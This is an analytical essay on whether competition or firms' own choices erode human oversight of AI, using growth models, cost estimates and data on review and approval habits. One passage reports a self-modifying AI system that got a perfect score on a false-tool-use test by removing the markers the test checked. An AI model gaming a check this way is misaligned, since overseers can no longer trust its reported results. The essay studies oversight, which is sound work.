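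### Employers who discriminate

Discrimination in hiring offers a different kind of evidence, because it is a costly practice that economists expected markets to remove. In *The Economics of Discrimination* (1957), the American economist Gary Becker described employers who dislike hiring members of some group. They pass over capable workers and pay more for others, so they earn less than employers who hire on merit. With free entry and enough competition, unprejudiced employers should expand and the others should shrink or sell up. Becker's argument has the same form as the one about reviewers, and researchers have had longer to test it.

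If employers pay women less than their work is worth, those who hire more women should make larger profits. *Market Forces and Sex Discrimination* (Hellerstein, Neumark and Troske, 2002) tested this with data on American plants and firms. It found the pattern among plants with considerable power over their prices but not among plants in more competitive markets, which fits Becker's view that competition leaves little room for discrimination. It also found little evidence that employers with few women grew more slowly or were more likely to change owners over the following five years.

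Weber and Zulehner (2014), in *Competition and Gender Prejudice*, studied closures among Austrian start-ups. They treated a share of women employees that was unusually low for a firm's industry as a sign of prejudice. Firms with a low share closed about 18 months earlier than firms with a typical share, while firms with an unusually high share survived about as long as typical ones. The surviving low-share firms hired more women over time, so part of the change came from firms altering their own practice.

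To convert 18 months into a growth gap, we need to know how long start-ups usually last. If they lasted ten years on average, with a constant risk of closure, shortening that average by 18 months would raise the yearly closure rate from 10 to about 11.8 percent. With no other difference in growth, the share of shorter-lived firms would fall from 90 to 10 percent in about 250 years.

The sociologist Devah Pager measured discrimination more directly. In 2004, she and her colleagues sent Black and white applicants with equivalent résumés to apply for the same entry-level jobs in New York City, and recorded which employers treated them differently. In *Are Firms That Discriminate More Likely to Go Out of Business?* (2016), she checked which of the employers were still operating in 2010. Of those that had discriminated, 36 percent had closed, compared with 17 percent of the others.

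If closures happened at a steady rate over the six years, the gap was about 4.3 percentage points a year, and at that rate the decline from 90 to 10 percent would take about a century. This is several times faster than any row in the table. But the sample was small, the period included the 2008 financial crisis, and each employer's treatment of a single set of applicants is a noisy measure of its usual practice. The calculation also weights firms equally, whereas the overseen share is weighted by sales.

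The three studies' findings range from no detectable effect on growth in five years to a doubling of closures in six. The results may differ partly because the studies examined different outcomes and types of firm. Hellerstein and her colleagues studied growth and takeovers among existing employers, while the other two studied closures, and Weber and Zulehner looked only at start-ups. Selection could work mainly by closing weak young firms, with little effect on the relative growth of older ones.

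Poor management could also produce the higher closure rates. A manager who turns away good applicants because of their race may be careless in other ways, such as setting prices badly or keeping poor accounts. The firm would then be more likely to close even if discrimination itself cost it nothing. Pager's experiment gives good evidence on who discriminated because it randomised the applicants, but it did not randomise which firms had prejudiced managers. In the Austrian data, a low share of women might similarly reflect a firm's products or working hours, even within one industry.

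The same problem could hide how much human oversight slows a firm's growth. Suppose good management adds five percentage points to a firm's yearly growth, and that 60 percent of overseen firms are well managed but only 40 percent of the others are. Good management then gives overseen firms an average advantage of one point. If reviewers slow growth by one point, a simple comparison will show no gap between the two groups. If careless managers are the first to dismiss reviewers, firms without oversight could even grow more slowly than overseen firms, although reviewers still slow the overseen firms' growth.

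### How much data a direct test needs

Luck makes a small growth gap hard to see even without this problem. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a gap s at the usual 5 percent significance level, a comparison of two equal groups needs about

observations in each group = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × σ² ÷ s²

With σ at 0.30 and s at 0.01, the comparison requires about 14,000 firm-years in each group. Detecting a gap of half a point would require about 56,000, and a quarter of a point about 226,000. Large firms require less data. With Gabaix's σ of 0.12 for the 100 largest American firms, detecting a one-point gap requires about 2,300 firm-years in each group, still more than two decades of data on 200 such firms.

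By the same formula, a five-year study like the one by Hellerstein and her colleagues would need about 2,800 firms in each group to detect a gap of one point a year. If a smaller study found no gap, that would be weak evidence that the gap was zero.

Following the same firms for longer only partly makes up for having fewer of them. A ten-year study would need about 1,400 firms in each group if firms had no lasting differences in growth, but about 1,800 if those differences had a standard deviation of five percentage points. With differences that large, a study of any length would need at least about 400 firms in each group, because extra years don't average out lasting differences between firms.

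The data would have to record who could review or stop each firm's AI systems before the period over which growth is measured, since a firm already shrinking may dismiss reviewers to save money. They would also have to include closures and distinguish them from mergers and missing accounts. To separate the effect of oversight from that of management quality, researchers could follow the same firms before and after they dropped oversight, or use a legal rule that required reviewers only above a certain firm size. Firms just above and just below the threshold should have similar managers, so a difference in their later growth would be better evidence of how reviewers affect growth.

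## How much does human oversight cost, and what does it return?

Until someone collects growth data on thousands of firms, we can estimate the growth gap from what firms pay for human oversight and what they would lose without it. The estimates in the last section assumed that oversight makes a firm 5 percent less productive.

### The wages of reviewers

*Study to Support an Impact Assessment of Regulatory Requirements for Artificial Intelligence* (Renda, Arroyo and colleagues, 2021), which the European Commission ordered while preparing the EU's AI Act, puts the cost of human oversight at €7,764 for an average AI system. This consists of €6,400 a year for a tenth of a data scientist's post, €500 for software and €864 for 27 hours of administration and training. The study's reference system is worth €170,000, so oversight costs about 4.6 percent of its value. The Commission's *Impact assessment/Proposal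 for a Regulation laying down requirements for Artificial Intelligence* lists recurrent costs of €5,000 to €8,000 per application for complying with the Act's substantive requirements.

At a firm with 100 employees and one such system, a tenth of a post is 0.1 percent of the staff. With the slope of 0.11 from the last section, the growth gap would be about 0.01 percentage points a year. At that rate, the overseen share would take about 40,000 years to fall from 90 to 10 percent. The firm would need 50 such systems to reach the 5 percent cost assumed earlier.

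Renda and colleagues acknowledged that their figure is rough, because they did not know how many systems already had enough oversight or what kind regulators would accept. Most experts at a workshop on the study thought its labour rate of €32 an hour was too low for AI specialists. The larger problem is that the estimate treats oversight as a fixed cost per system, which suits a stable system that one person can monitor part-time. If people have to read each piece of the AI's output, the cost rises with the amount of output.

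Software companies are the best-documented example of the second kind. Programmers submit each code change as a pull request, which a colleague usually reviews before it goes into the product. The Decoder's *Google says 75 percent of its new code is now written by AI* reports that the AI-generated share of Google's new code rose from 25 percent in October 2024 to 75 percent, and that human developers still review that code.

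Other companies have found it hard to keep up human review. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a mid-sized software company whose chief technology officer told them in June 2025 to double their output with AI. By April 2026, the company was producing 3.1 times as many code changes as in early 2025, with 1.5 times as many people reviewing them. The share of changes that a person reviewed fell from 89 to 68 percent, and the share on which a reviewer commented fell from about 39 to 21 percent. Automated review rose from about 19 to 84 percent of changes.

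The total amount of human review increased, although these percentages do not show it. Multiplying them by the number of changes, we find that people reviewed about 2.4 times as many changes as before and commented on about 1.7 times as many. To keep commenting on 39 percent of changes, they would have needed to comment on 3.1 times as many as before. The company therefore probably spent more on human oversight but got less of it per change. He and colleagues counted reviews, not hours, so their data do not give a wage cost.

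Cheaper AI also makes the same reviewer relatively more expensive. In the claims market, checking adds 20 cents to $10.00 of other costs, or 2 percent. If better AI cuts those other costs to $5.00 and checking still costs 20 cents, oversight adds 4 percent.

Open-source software shows a milder decline in review for most contributors. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers the public code of 224 organisations that work on AI. People other than the author reviewed about 80 percent of changes with no sign of AI use, the same as in early 2024. They reviewed changes with traceable AI use less often, with a median gap of 8.1 percentage points. This gap disappears when the analysis weights by contributor, so a few heavy users may account for most of it. For people who run fleets of AI agents, the review rate fell below 30 percent. But it was already only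 about 50 percent in early 2024, before such agents were in use, so agents can explain at most the later drop of about 20 points.

AI can also make checking cheaper. In the survey for *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), 79 percent of developers used AI to understand a change or guide their review of it. Between 13 and 23 percent let AI write review comments on its own, which saves more wages but is no longer human oversight. Interviews for the study suggest that teams turn to AI review because they have more changes to review, rather than that AI review leads to more changes.

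### The cost of waiting

Checking also delays the work, and the delay can cost much more than the reviewer's wages. Suppose an AI agent works through a project in steps, and a person must approve each step before the next can start. Each review takes 15 minutes, at $60 an hour, but the reviewer is often busy, so the agent waits two hours on average.

| Time the AI needs per step | Steps in 40 hours without review | Steps in 40 hours with review | Output lost |
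|---|---|---|---|
| 8 hours | 5 | 4 | 20% |
| 2 hours | 20 | 10 | 50% |
| 30 minutes | 80 | 16 | 80% |
| 3 minutes | 800 | 19.5 | 98% |

The wage cost is $15 a step in every row. Waiting for review slows a firm by a larger factor as the AI gets faster, because the wait stays at two hours while the AI's own work takes less time. When the AI goes from 30 minutes a step to 3, a firm without review becomes ten times as fast, while a firm with review becomes only 22 percent faster.

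The loss is much smaller if the AI can do other work while it waits. A claims processor has thousands of unrelated claims, so it can keep its AI busy and loses only the customers who dislike the delay. The loss is largest when each step depends on the one before, as in a long software or research project.

The cost also depends on the kind of oversight. Renda and colleagues distinguish four kinds: a person approves each output before it takes effect, a person can review it afterwards, a person watches the system and can stop it, or the designers build limits into the system. Only the first delays every decision. A firm could therefore avoid most of the cost in the table by checking finished work and being able to stop the system, but it would then catch some errors too late.

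In a public consultation that the study analyses, some respondents worried about oversight where very fast responses matter, such as in high-frequency trading or avoiding an accident. Others pointed out that human intervention can make an accurate system less accurate. The study's figure of €7,764 does not include the cost of lost speed.

He and colleagues found that, after the company set its target, AI-written changes took about 20 percent longer than others to get from the first human review to final acceptance, comparing changes of similar size by the same author in the same month. Among changes on which a reviewer commented, the slowest tenth took more than about 63 hours from start to finish before the surge in volume, more than 114 at its worst and more than 73 in 2026. Average waits can be much shorter. Overall times at the company improved again in 2026 mainly because more changes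 skipped this kind of review.

### When oversight pays for itself

Oversight raises a firm's profit on average if

yearly chance of a failure that it prevents × loss from that failure > yearly cost of oversight

At the EU figure of €7,764 a year, oversight breaks even if it prevents one €1 million failure every 129 years, or one €100,000 failure about every 13 years.

Suppose the claims firm handles a million claims a year, so that checking costs $200,000. If each wrongly paid claim costs the firm $500, the reviewers pay for themselves by catching 400 mistakes a year, or one in every 2,500 claims. They could also pay for themselves by reducing the risk of a large failure. If a faulty update to the AI model would cost the firm $5 million, they would need to lower the yearly chance of one by 4 percentage points.

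Only the failures that oversight prevents count in the condition. If the yearly chance of a bad update is 12 percent and reviewers would stop a third of them, the relevant chance is 4 percent. The yearly cost should include the cost of waiting and of any correct decisions that reviewers overturn. If the return exceeds the cost and the firm reinvests the extra profit, the growth gap changes sign and competition favours oversight.

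There is less evidence on the return from human oversight than on its cost. As human review declined at the company that He and colleagues studied, the share of code changes that developers later had to undo did not rise, so the abandoned reviews had apparently prevented few such failures. But the study could not measure outages, security problems or code that slowly becomes harder to maintain, and one rare outage could outweigh years of savings.

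Managers also have trouble learning about rare failures. If dismissing the reviewers adds a 4 percent yearly chance of a large loss, a firm without them has a 66 percent chance of avoiding that loss for ten years, so most managers who dismissed their reviewers would see only the savings over that period.

### Reviewers who do not check

A firm can pay for oversight and get little protection in return, because its employees decide how carefully to check. Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026), in *Delegation and Verification under AI*, model a worker who can do a task by hand or give it to an AI, and who then chooses how much effort to put into verifying the result. If the worker finds an error, the worker redoes the task. For each task given to the AI, the net gain from checking is

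chance that the AI is wrong × chance of catching the error × value of redoing the task − cost of checking

This is the break-even condition for a single task. The value of redoing the task by hand is the worker's gain from succeeding rather than failing, times the chance of succeeding, minus the effort.

The worker's payoff is linear in the probability of delegating, so the best choice is almost always to delegate everything or nothing. Workers therefore fall into three groups: those who do the work by hand, those who delegate and check, and those who delegate without checking. A small change in the AI or in a worker's ability can move the worker abruptly from one group to another.

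In the paper's main example, the worker gains 8 from a success and loses 6 from a failure, a difference of 14. The worker succeeds 75 percent of the time and the AI 65 percent. Suppose doing the task by hand takes effort equivalent to a loss of 2.5, and the worker cannot spot the AI's mistakes. Delegating lowers the chance of success by 10 percentage points, which reduces the worker's expected payoff by 0.10 × 14 = 1.4, but it saves 2.5 in effort. The worker therefore delegates and is 1.1 better off.

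The employer has more at stake, gaining 14 from a success and losing 12 from a failure, and bears 30 percent of the cost of the worker's effort. It loses 0.10 × 26 = 2.6 and saves 0.75, so it is 1.85 worse off, even though the worker has acted rationally and has not overestimated the AI.

A more accurate AI can lower the success rate. If doing the task by hand costs another worker only 1, that worker does not delegate to an AI that is right 65 percent of the time, because the saving of 1 is less than the expected loss of 1.4. If the AI improves to 70 percent, the expected loss drops to 0.7, so the worker delegates every task and the success rate falls from 75 to 70 percent.

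Huang and colleagues use data on X-ray diagnosis to show how to measure the quantities in the model. Working alone, one clinician diagnosed 44.7 percent of cases fully correctly. With help from an AI that was right in 36.8 percent of cases, the clinician's figure fell to 39.5 percent, and the time per case fell by about a third. By the model's formulas, the clinician caught about 9 percent of the AI's errors. The data cover only 38 cases, and the fall in accuracy is a difference of two cases, so the example is too small to test the model.

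The company studied by He and colleagues may have a similar problem. Throughout the study period, its reviewers approved about half of all code changes without writing anything. Some of these approvals surely followed a careful reading, but a firm whose reviewers approve without looking pays for oversight and gets almost none of the return. According to Huang and colleagues, more workers check when their employer pays them for checks it can observe. That payment adds to the cost of oversight.

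### Independent failures and common shocks

Two kinds of failure with the same probability and the same loss can affect selection differently, depending on whether they strike firms one at a time or all together.

Suppose 1,000 equal firms have no reviewers, and each has a 1 percent chance a year of a failure that destroys 80 percent of its sales. If the failures are independent, about ten firms fail each year, and the group's total sales are 0.8 percent lower than they would have been. If all the firms instead use the same AI model, and it fails about once a century, the group's sales drop to a fifth of their previous level in a single year. Averaged over a century, that loss lowers growth by ln(5) ÷ 100, or 1.6 percentage points a year.

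Each firm faces the same risk whether failures are independent or come from a common shock, but the risk to the group differs. When failures are independent, the many firms that escape keep the group's total growing, so we can average the growth factors first and then take the logarithm. A common shock hits every firm, and the group must grow fivefold to recover. In that case we have to average the logarithms of the growth factors, which gives large losses much more weight.

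The table shows how much yearly growth a group of firms would gain from complete protection against a failure that has a 1 percent chance of happening each year.

| Sales lost in a failure | Independent failures | Common shock |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.20 points | 0.22 points |
| 50% | 0.50 points | 0.69 points |
| 80% | 0.80 points | 1.61 points |
| 95% | 0.95 points | 3.00 points |

If oversight gives this protection and slows growth by one percentage point a year, competition works slightly against it when an 80 percent loss strikes firms independently, but favours it by 0.6 points a year when the loss strikes all unreviewed firms at once. For small losses, it hardly matters whether they strike firms independently or all at once.

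The independent column also assumes many firms. If one firm does all the unreviewed business in a market, any failure of that firm is a common shock for its type.

An advantage of this kind does not show up in most years. Suppose firms with human oversight start with half the market. There is a 90 percent chance that the common shock does not occur for a decade, in which case their share falls to 47.5 percent. If the shock comes the following year, their share rises to about 82 percent. Anyone who measured growth only during the quiet decade would conclude that competition was removing oversight.

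Human oversight protects against a shared failure only if reviewers can limit the damage, for example by stopping a faulty model and handling urgent claims by hand. Reviewers who rely on the same model to do their checking probably don't provide that protection.

### Insurance that selection can favour

Lo and Zhao show how a practice that slows growth in normal times can survive as a hedge because it reduces losses in a crisis. If, after a shared failure, people prefer to restore the AI systems that have served them, a family of systems does best when some of its systems serve people and the rest use all their resources to copy themselves.

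If targeting is perfect and a family cannot restore itself, selection favours having a share p ÷ c of systems serve people, up to 1, where p is the chance of a shared failure per cycle and c is the fraction of its resources that a system spends on serving people. If p is 5 percent and c is 10 percent, half of the systems serve people.

The favoured share depends on how well people choose which systems to restore. If they restore 90 percent of the systems that served them and 10 percent of the others, the share drops from 50 to 38 percent. If they restore fewer than about 74 percent of the first group and correspondingly more of the second, it drops to zero. Self-repair also lowers the share. With perfect targeting, a family that can restore itself a tenth as well as people can has a favoured share of 41 percent.

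Customers could play the same role for firms. After a shared AI model fails, they might return first to firms whose reviewers had limited the damage. Oversight would then help a firm most when its rivals are weakest. But if customers can't tell which firms had reviewers, overseen firms pay for oversight and get no more business than anyone else.

In an appendix, Lo and Zhao apply the same reasoning to people who keep skills that do not depend on AI. Keeping such skills lowers a person's number of offspring by a fraction c in normal times. In an AI-dependent failure, which has a chance of p per human generation, only people with these skills have offspring. If a type of person keeps the skills with probability f, its expected log growth is

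p × ln[f(1 − c)] + (1 − p) × ln(1 − cf)

As f increases, the first term rises at the rate p ÷ f and the second falls at the rate (1 − p)c ÷ (1 − cf). The two rates are equal when f is p ÷ c, so selection favours an independent share of p ÷ c, capped at 1.

The favoured share may be too small for people to control AI. In one of the paper's examples, independence costs 30 percent and each AI training and deployment cycle has a 0.2 percent chance of failure. With 50 cycles in a human generation, the chance of at least one failure, p, is 9.5 percent, and the favoured share is 32 percent. People in this example would need a share of at least 40 percent to penalise uncooperative AI systems strongly enough. As AI becomes more reliable, both p and the favoured share fall.

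Let f be the part of a firm's business that its staff could run without AI. Suppose the AI fails completely in 2 percent of years, and independence lowers the yearly growth factor by 5 percent in the part of the business that has it. The formula then gives a best f of 2 ÷ 5, or 40 percent. A firm with 40 percent independence grows on average 3.9 percentage points a year more slowly than a firm that relies on AI completely and never suffers a failure. The gap would be 5.2 points with 10 percent independence, because a failure would nearly destroy the firm, and 5.1 points with full independence.

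The assumption that only the independent part of a firm survives a failure is too strong for most firms. An insurer whose AI stopped for a week would lose money and customers, but not everything. If the dependent part of the business keeps 20 percent of its size in a failure, the independent share that selection favours falls from 40 to 14 percent. If it keeps more than about 28 percent, selection favours no independence.

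A firm may also be unable to combine operations that depend on AI with operations that don't. Lo and Zhao show that if all members of an AI family must act alike, the family cannot hedge within itself and selection favours all or nothing. A firm with one company-wide rule is in a similar position. If the dependent part of a business shrinks to 20 percent of its size in a failure, a firm that relies on AI everywhere loses 3.2 points of growth a year to failures, while a fully independent firm loses 5.1 points to the costs of independence. A firm with a single rule would then be better off with no independence, although a firm with separate divisions should keep some.

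Lo and Zhao call their thresholds theoretical conditions, not forecasts, and know of no record of past failures from which to estimate p. Independence also differs somewhat from human oversight. A claims adjuster who still decides some cases alone can probably provide both, but a reviewer who only approves the AI's decisions may slowly lose the ability to make them.

### Harm to outsiders

So far, the break-even condition has included only the firm's own loss from a failure. A failure can also hurt people who are neither owners nor customers of the firm, and that harm reduces the firm's growth only if it leads to lawsuits, fines or lost business.

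Suppose the claims firm's reviewers prevent a failure that would otherwise have a 4 percent chance of happening each year. The failure would cost the firm $3 million, and patients whose insurer wrongly refused to cover their treatment would lose another $12 million. The reviewers cost $200,000 a year and save the firm an average of $120,000, so employing them leaves the firm $80,000 a year worse off. Counting the patients' losses, the reviewers save an average of $600,000 a year, three times what they cost. Competition selects on the firm's own costs and savings, so oversight declines in this market even though it is worth keeping.

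Making the firm liable for the whole $15 million would correct this only if the firm could pay. A firm worth $4 million can lose at most $4 million, because its fitness cannot fall below zero. Its expected loss is then $160,000 a year, which is still less than the reviewers cost. The gap between the harm and what the firm can pay is largest for small firms that run powerful AI systems, unless the law makes them carry insurance.

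A firm gains no competitive advantage from benefits of oversight that its rivals share equally. In Lo and Zhao's model, AI systems that serve people also support a larger and more capable human population, which helps every AI family to grow. Competing families share this benefit equally, so it gives no advantage to the families that provide it. Similarly, if one firm's reviewers find a fault in a widely used AI model and its developer repairs it for everyone, rivals without reviewers get the same repair.

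## Do firms lose oversight by being outcompeted or by changing their practice?

The growth gap changes the overseen share slowly because customers and capital have to move from one firm to another. A firm that dismisses its reviewers lowers that share at once, so growth rates don't limit how fast the transmission effect can act.

### Do corporations evolve?

In 2007, the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky argued in *No Evolutions for Corporations or Nanodevices* that market selection is too weak to shape companies the way natural selection shapes animals. He was answering the claim that selection pressure exists wherever resources are limited and competitors can pass on their characteristics. Yudkowsky thought the claim left out the important question of how much pressure there is.

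He argued that selection accumulates only when competitors copy themselves faithfully for many generations, differ substantially in how much they reproduce, and keep a lasting link between a trait and reproduction. DNA meets these conditions. It copies itself with about one error per hundred million bases, so a gene with a 3 percent advantage can spread over 768 generations, and genes that depend on it can then spread too.

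Companies get much of their character from a few executives, who can't be copied when the company spins off a subsidiary. If a company no longer resembles its ancestor of four generations ago, the effects of any selection before then have been lost. Yudkowsky estimated that even with perfect copying, companies would have had at most ten generations. He accepted that incompetent firms go bankrupt, but thought this explained little about how the surviving firms work, because people had designed their complicated features.

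One commenter replied that a dramatic change doesn't require a complicated new feature. For example, if tiny robots copy themselves until a separate circuit stops them, a single mutation that disables the circuit could start unlimited growth. Human oversight resembles that circuit because a firm can abolish a good review process in a day, even if building it took years.

This is a good reply in the case of oversight, because Yudkowsky's conclusion was about complex adaptations. But it doesn't show that oversight would be lost quickly. The mutant robots would keep multiplying after all the others had stopped, so the gap in growth rates would be enormous, whereas in the claims market it is about one percentage point a year.

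Another commenter pointed out that companies can copy a successful idea without reproducing. A third objected that few American manufacturers had adopted statistical quality control, although W. Edwards Deming and others had promoted it from the 1930s to the mid-1980s. The second commenter, who had called copying likely, then called it only conceivable. But firms can dismiss reviewers without the training and new routines that quality control requires, so Deming's experience may be a poor guide to how fast they would copy a competitor that removed oversight.

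A firm can spread its practice by growing, without having offspring. Yudkowsky's point about inheritance still matters in a different form, because the firm has to keep the practice long enough for small yearly differences in growth to add up.

### Adding switching to the model

We can include changes of practice by adding two terms to the logistic equation:

dp/dt = −s·p(1 − p) − u·p + v(1 − p)

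Here u is the yearly rate at which overseen firms drop oversight, and v is the yearly rate at which other firms adopt it. The first term is the selection effect, and the other two make up the transmission effect.

Suppose half the market has oversight, the growth gap is 1 percent and u is 5 percent. Firms dropping oversight then reduce the overseen share by 2.5 percentage points a year, while selection reduces it by 0.25. The table shows how long the overseen share takes to fall from 90 to 10 percent if no firm adopts oversight.

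| Yearly rate of dropping oversight (u) | Years with no growth gap | Years with a growth gap of 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | never | 440 |
| 1% | 220 | 140 |
| 5% | 44 | 39 |
| 20% | 11.0 | 10.6 |

If firms drop oversight at 5 percent a year, the growth gap shortens the decline by only five years. Dropping and selection are equally strong when u, the yearly rate of dropping, equals s(1 − p), where s is the growth gap and p is the market share of firms with oversight. With a share of 90 percent and a gap of 1 percent, u is only 0.1 percent, or one overseen firm in a thousand each year. Selection is weakest when oversight is common, so changes of practice are especially likely to dominate early in a decline.

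Adoption can stop the decline altogether. With u at zero, the equation becomes

dp/dt = (1 − p)(v − s·p)

and the overseen share settles at v ÷ s, or at 100 percent if v is at least as large as s. With a growth gap of 1 percent, firms that adopt oversight at half a percent a year would hold the share at 50 percent. At 1 percent a year, they would eventually bring it to 100 percent, even though every one of them grows more slowly as a result.

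When firms switch in both directions, the model reproduces Yudkowsky's point about inheritance. If u and v are both 5 percent, a firm keeps its practice for 20 years on average, and a growth gap of 1 percent lowers the long-run overseen share from 50 percent to only 47.5 percent. If u and v are both 0.1 percent, a firm keeps its practice for about a thousand years on average, and the same gap lowers the share to 9 percent.

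### Copying the faster-growing firm

u and v are constants in the model, but managers may look at other firms before they decide. Suppose each firm compares itself once a year with another firm, chosen with probability proportional to market share, and copies that firm's practice if that firm grew faster.

With a growth gap of 1 percent and a σ of 0.30, a firm without reviewers outgrows a firm with them in about 50.9 percent of comparisons. When half the market has oversight, about a quarter of all firms switch each year, but almost as many adopt oversight as drop it. The net effect is the same as adding 1.9 percentage points to the growth gap. The overseen share would fall from 90 to 10 percent in about 150 years instead of 440.

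Managers would remove oversight much faster if they copied in only one direction. Suppose a tenth of the firms with reviewers that look at a firm without them dismiss their reviewers, regardless of which firm grew faster, and no firm copies the other way. This adds ten points to the growth gap, and the decline takes 40 years. Managers would therefore need a reason other than observed growth to imitate rapidly, such as a visible saving on wages or a belief about where the industry is going.

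In both cases the overseen share follows the same S-shaped path that selection produces, so we would need data on individual firms to tell copying from selection.

### Learning and deliberate search

*Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (Lo and Zhao) compares three ways for a population to adapt. In each generation, the environment is in one of two states, and each individual bets on one of them. Only those who bet correctly reproduce. A family grows fastest in the long run if the fraction of its members who bet on a state equals that state's probability.

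In the paper's main example, the probability of one state rises permanently from 40 to 60 percent. One individual in ten thousand already belongs to a family that bets in the new best proportion, and the rest still bet in the old one. The paper measures how long the population takes to recover the growth it loses by betting wrongly.

- **Darwinian evolution:** each family keeps its behaviour, so the population adapts only as the better family outgrows the other.
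- **Lamarckian evolution:** the poorly adapted family also learns. In each generation it moves a fraction λ of the remaining distance towards the best behaviour and passes the improvement on.
- **Agent-directed evolution:** the poorly adapted family first creates one or more variants of its behaviour. An outside evaluator picks the best variant, and the family then learns from there.

Theorem 4 of the paper shows that agent-directed evolution is fastest and Darwinian evolution slowest, provided that the population has to get close enough to the best behaviour and that

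λ > 1 − e^(−Δ)

where Δ is the better family's initial advantage in expected log growth per generation. In the example, Δ is 0.081, so λ has to exceed 7.8 percent, and Lo and Zhao set it at 10 percent. Removing 99 percent of the initial growth loss then takes about 145 generations by Darwinian evolution, 22 by Lamarckian evolution and 6.2 by agent-directed evolution with one variant per generation. Five variants reduce the last figure to 4.1.

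The condition matters because slow learning can delay adaptation. With a λ of 1 percent, the Lamarckian population needs 223 generations, more than it would without learning. As the poorly adapted family improves, it becomes more like the other family, which weakens selection between them.

Suppose the market rewards firms that have no reviewers. Darwinian evolution then corresponds to firms with reviewers losing market share, and Lamarckian evolution to firms cutting some of their remaining oversight each year. A firm that tries different review policies in several teams and keeps the most profitable one is doing something like agent-directed search.

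The numbers of generations don't carry over to firms, because the behaviour in the paper hedges bets rather than carrying a fixed cost. But a similar condition should hold. If s is the growth gap and λ is the fraction of remaining oversight that firms cut each year, selection alone eventually multiplies the remaining oversight by about e^(−s) each year, while firms' own cuts multiply it by 1 − λ. With a growth gap of 1 percent, changes in practice erode oversight faster than selection in the long run if firms cut more than about 1 percent of their remaining oversight a year, a condition that is very easy to meet.

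### Learning the wrong lesson

Theorem 5 also covers a case where the evaluator is wrong about which behaviour is best, so search and learning aim at the wrong target while reproduction still depends on the real environment. The family improves as quickly as before by the evaluator's measure, but its real growth loss never disappears. Creating more variants only brings it to the wrong behaviour sooner.

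Lo and Zhao give an example from the Darwin Gödel Machine, an AI system that modifies its own code. One of its descendants got a perfect score on a test for false claims of tool use by removing the markers the test relied on.

A firm could make a similar mistake if it judged its review policies by output per quarter, which rarely reflects the failures that reviewers prevent. If it did, experimenting more would lead it to abandon its reviewers sooner, even if keeping them would have made it grow faster in the long run.

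In Lo and Zhao's model, selection would eventually correct the mistake, because the well-adapted family never changes its behaviour and keeps growing faster. But the correction can be very slow. If firms with the right amount of review hold 10 percent of a market and grow half a percentage point faster than the rest, they need about 440 years to reach half the market. If these firms copy their rivals in the meantime, the correction may never happen.

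A correct evaluator would not necessarily protect oversight either. In this model the best behaviour is the one that grows fastest, so harm to people outside the firm doesn't count.

### How quickly approval habits change

AI coding agents provide the best data on people changing how closely they supervise AI. These systems write software and can run commands on a programmer's computer, often after asking for permission. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that new users of its coding agent, Claude Code, let it act without any manual approval in about 20 percent of sessions. Among users with about 750 sessions, the figure was over 40 percent. All of them had signed up within the previous five months, so the heaviest users changed their habits in less than half a year.

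The same users interrupted the agent more as they gained experience, in about 9 percent of turns compared with 5 percent for new users. Anthropic interprets this as a change in how they supervise, from approving each action to watching and stepping in. The rise in automatic approval therefore overstates the loss of oversight. Among Anthropic's own staff, however, interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session between August and December 2025, while the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled.

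By June 2026, 49.5 percent of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that let some commands run without approval, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). That share was rising by about one percentage point a week. If half the firms in a market had oversight and the other half grew 1 percent a year faster, the overseen share would take four years to fall by one percentage point through competition alone.

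A supplier can also change the practice of many firms at once. In August 2026, Anthropic replaced user approval of each action with an automated check as the default for new Claude Code sessions on several plans. Customers can switch back, and Anthropic still recommends human review for high-stakes changes to systems in use. One customer, Garner Health, used a single setting to apply the automated check to all 550 of its employees.

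The approvals that this change replaced may have given little protection. Users were approving 97 percent of permission requests. Anthropic paid 1,053 testers to work with the agent and showed each one a clearly dangerous command. The testers stopped 13.6 percent of these commands, and the automated check stopped 89 percent. Testers who had seen at least 50 requests stopped about 5 percent. All the testers were working in a test environment, so they may have been less careful than with their own code, and Anthropic has an interest in the result.

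Oversight can also lapse without any decision to drop it. In interviews for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), software practitioners described clicking through familiar requests and sometimes skipping review when short of time. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the generated code, 61 percent still often approved at least one type of action without looking closely. A firm could truthfully report that its staff review all code even if nobody pays much attention to what the agent does while writing it.

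Surveys of companies give conflicting results. *The Dangerous Drop in Human Oversight of Autonomous AI* (Krishna, 2026) reports that the proportion of organisations requiring human review before high-risk AI actions fell from 40 to 25 percent in six months. The figures come from JumpCloud, which sells IT management software. Selection alone could produce such a fall in market share only if firms without review doubled in size relative to the others within those six months. Unless the two surveys reached very different kinds of organisation, nearly all of the change must have come from firms changing their own rules.

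Willingness to give AI agents more autonomy can change even faster. According to PYMNTS (2026), 98.3 percent of the chief product officers it surveyed in August 2025 refused to give AI agents meaningful autonomy, and by November 63.3 percent did. These figures measure what executives were willing to allow, so actual practice may have changed less.

Large firms have also been adopting some kinds of oversight. In KPMG's *AI Quarterly Pulse Survey Q3 2025* (2025), the share of firms that would require a human in the loop because they were not yet comfortable with autonomous agents rose from 45 to 61 percent in one quarter. The share using a lighter approach, in which a person validates an agent's outputs but does not oversee each action, rose from 25 to 42 percent. The share using this lighter approach reached 57 percent in KPMG's *AI Quarterly Q1 2026 Pulse Survey* (2026) and fell to 52 percent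 in KPMG's *AI Quarterly Q2 2026 Pulse Survey* (2026). The last survey had 204 respondents, so the drop could easily be due to chance.

The KPMG and JumpCloud figures could both be right. A firm that stops approving each action and starts validating finished work would count as adopting oversight in one survey and dropping it in the other. Under a yes-or-no definition, its trait would stay at 1 even though the amount of oversight had fallen. The rates u and v therefore depend on which kind of oversight we track. The surveys suggest that both rates can be tens of percent a year while firms are still working out how to use AI agents.

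### Selection and practice in online communities

*Quantifying the selective, stochastic, and complementary drives of the institutional evolution* (Zhong, Frey and Hilbert, 2022) attempted to use the Price equation to separate the effect of competition from the effect of changes in practice for the rules of online communities. No comparable study yet exists for human oversight. The paper covers servers for the video game Minecraft, whose administrators install small programs that enforce rules. Some of these programs give administrators more control, while others share information, help players communicate or support trade.

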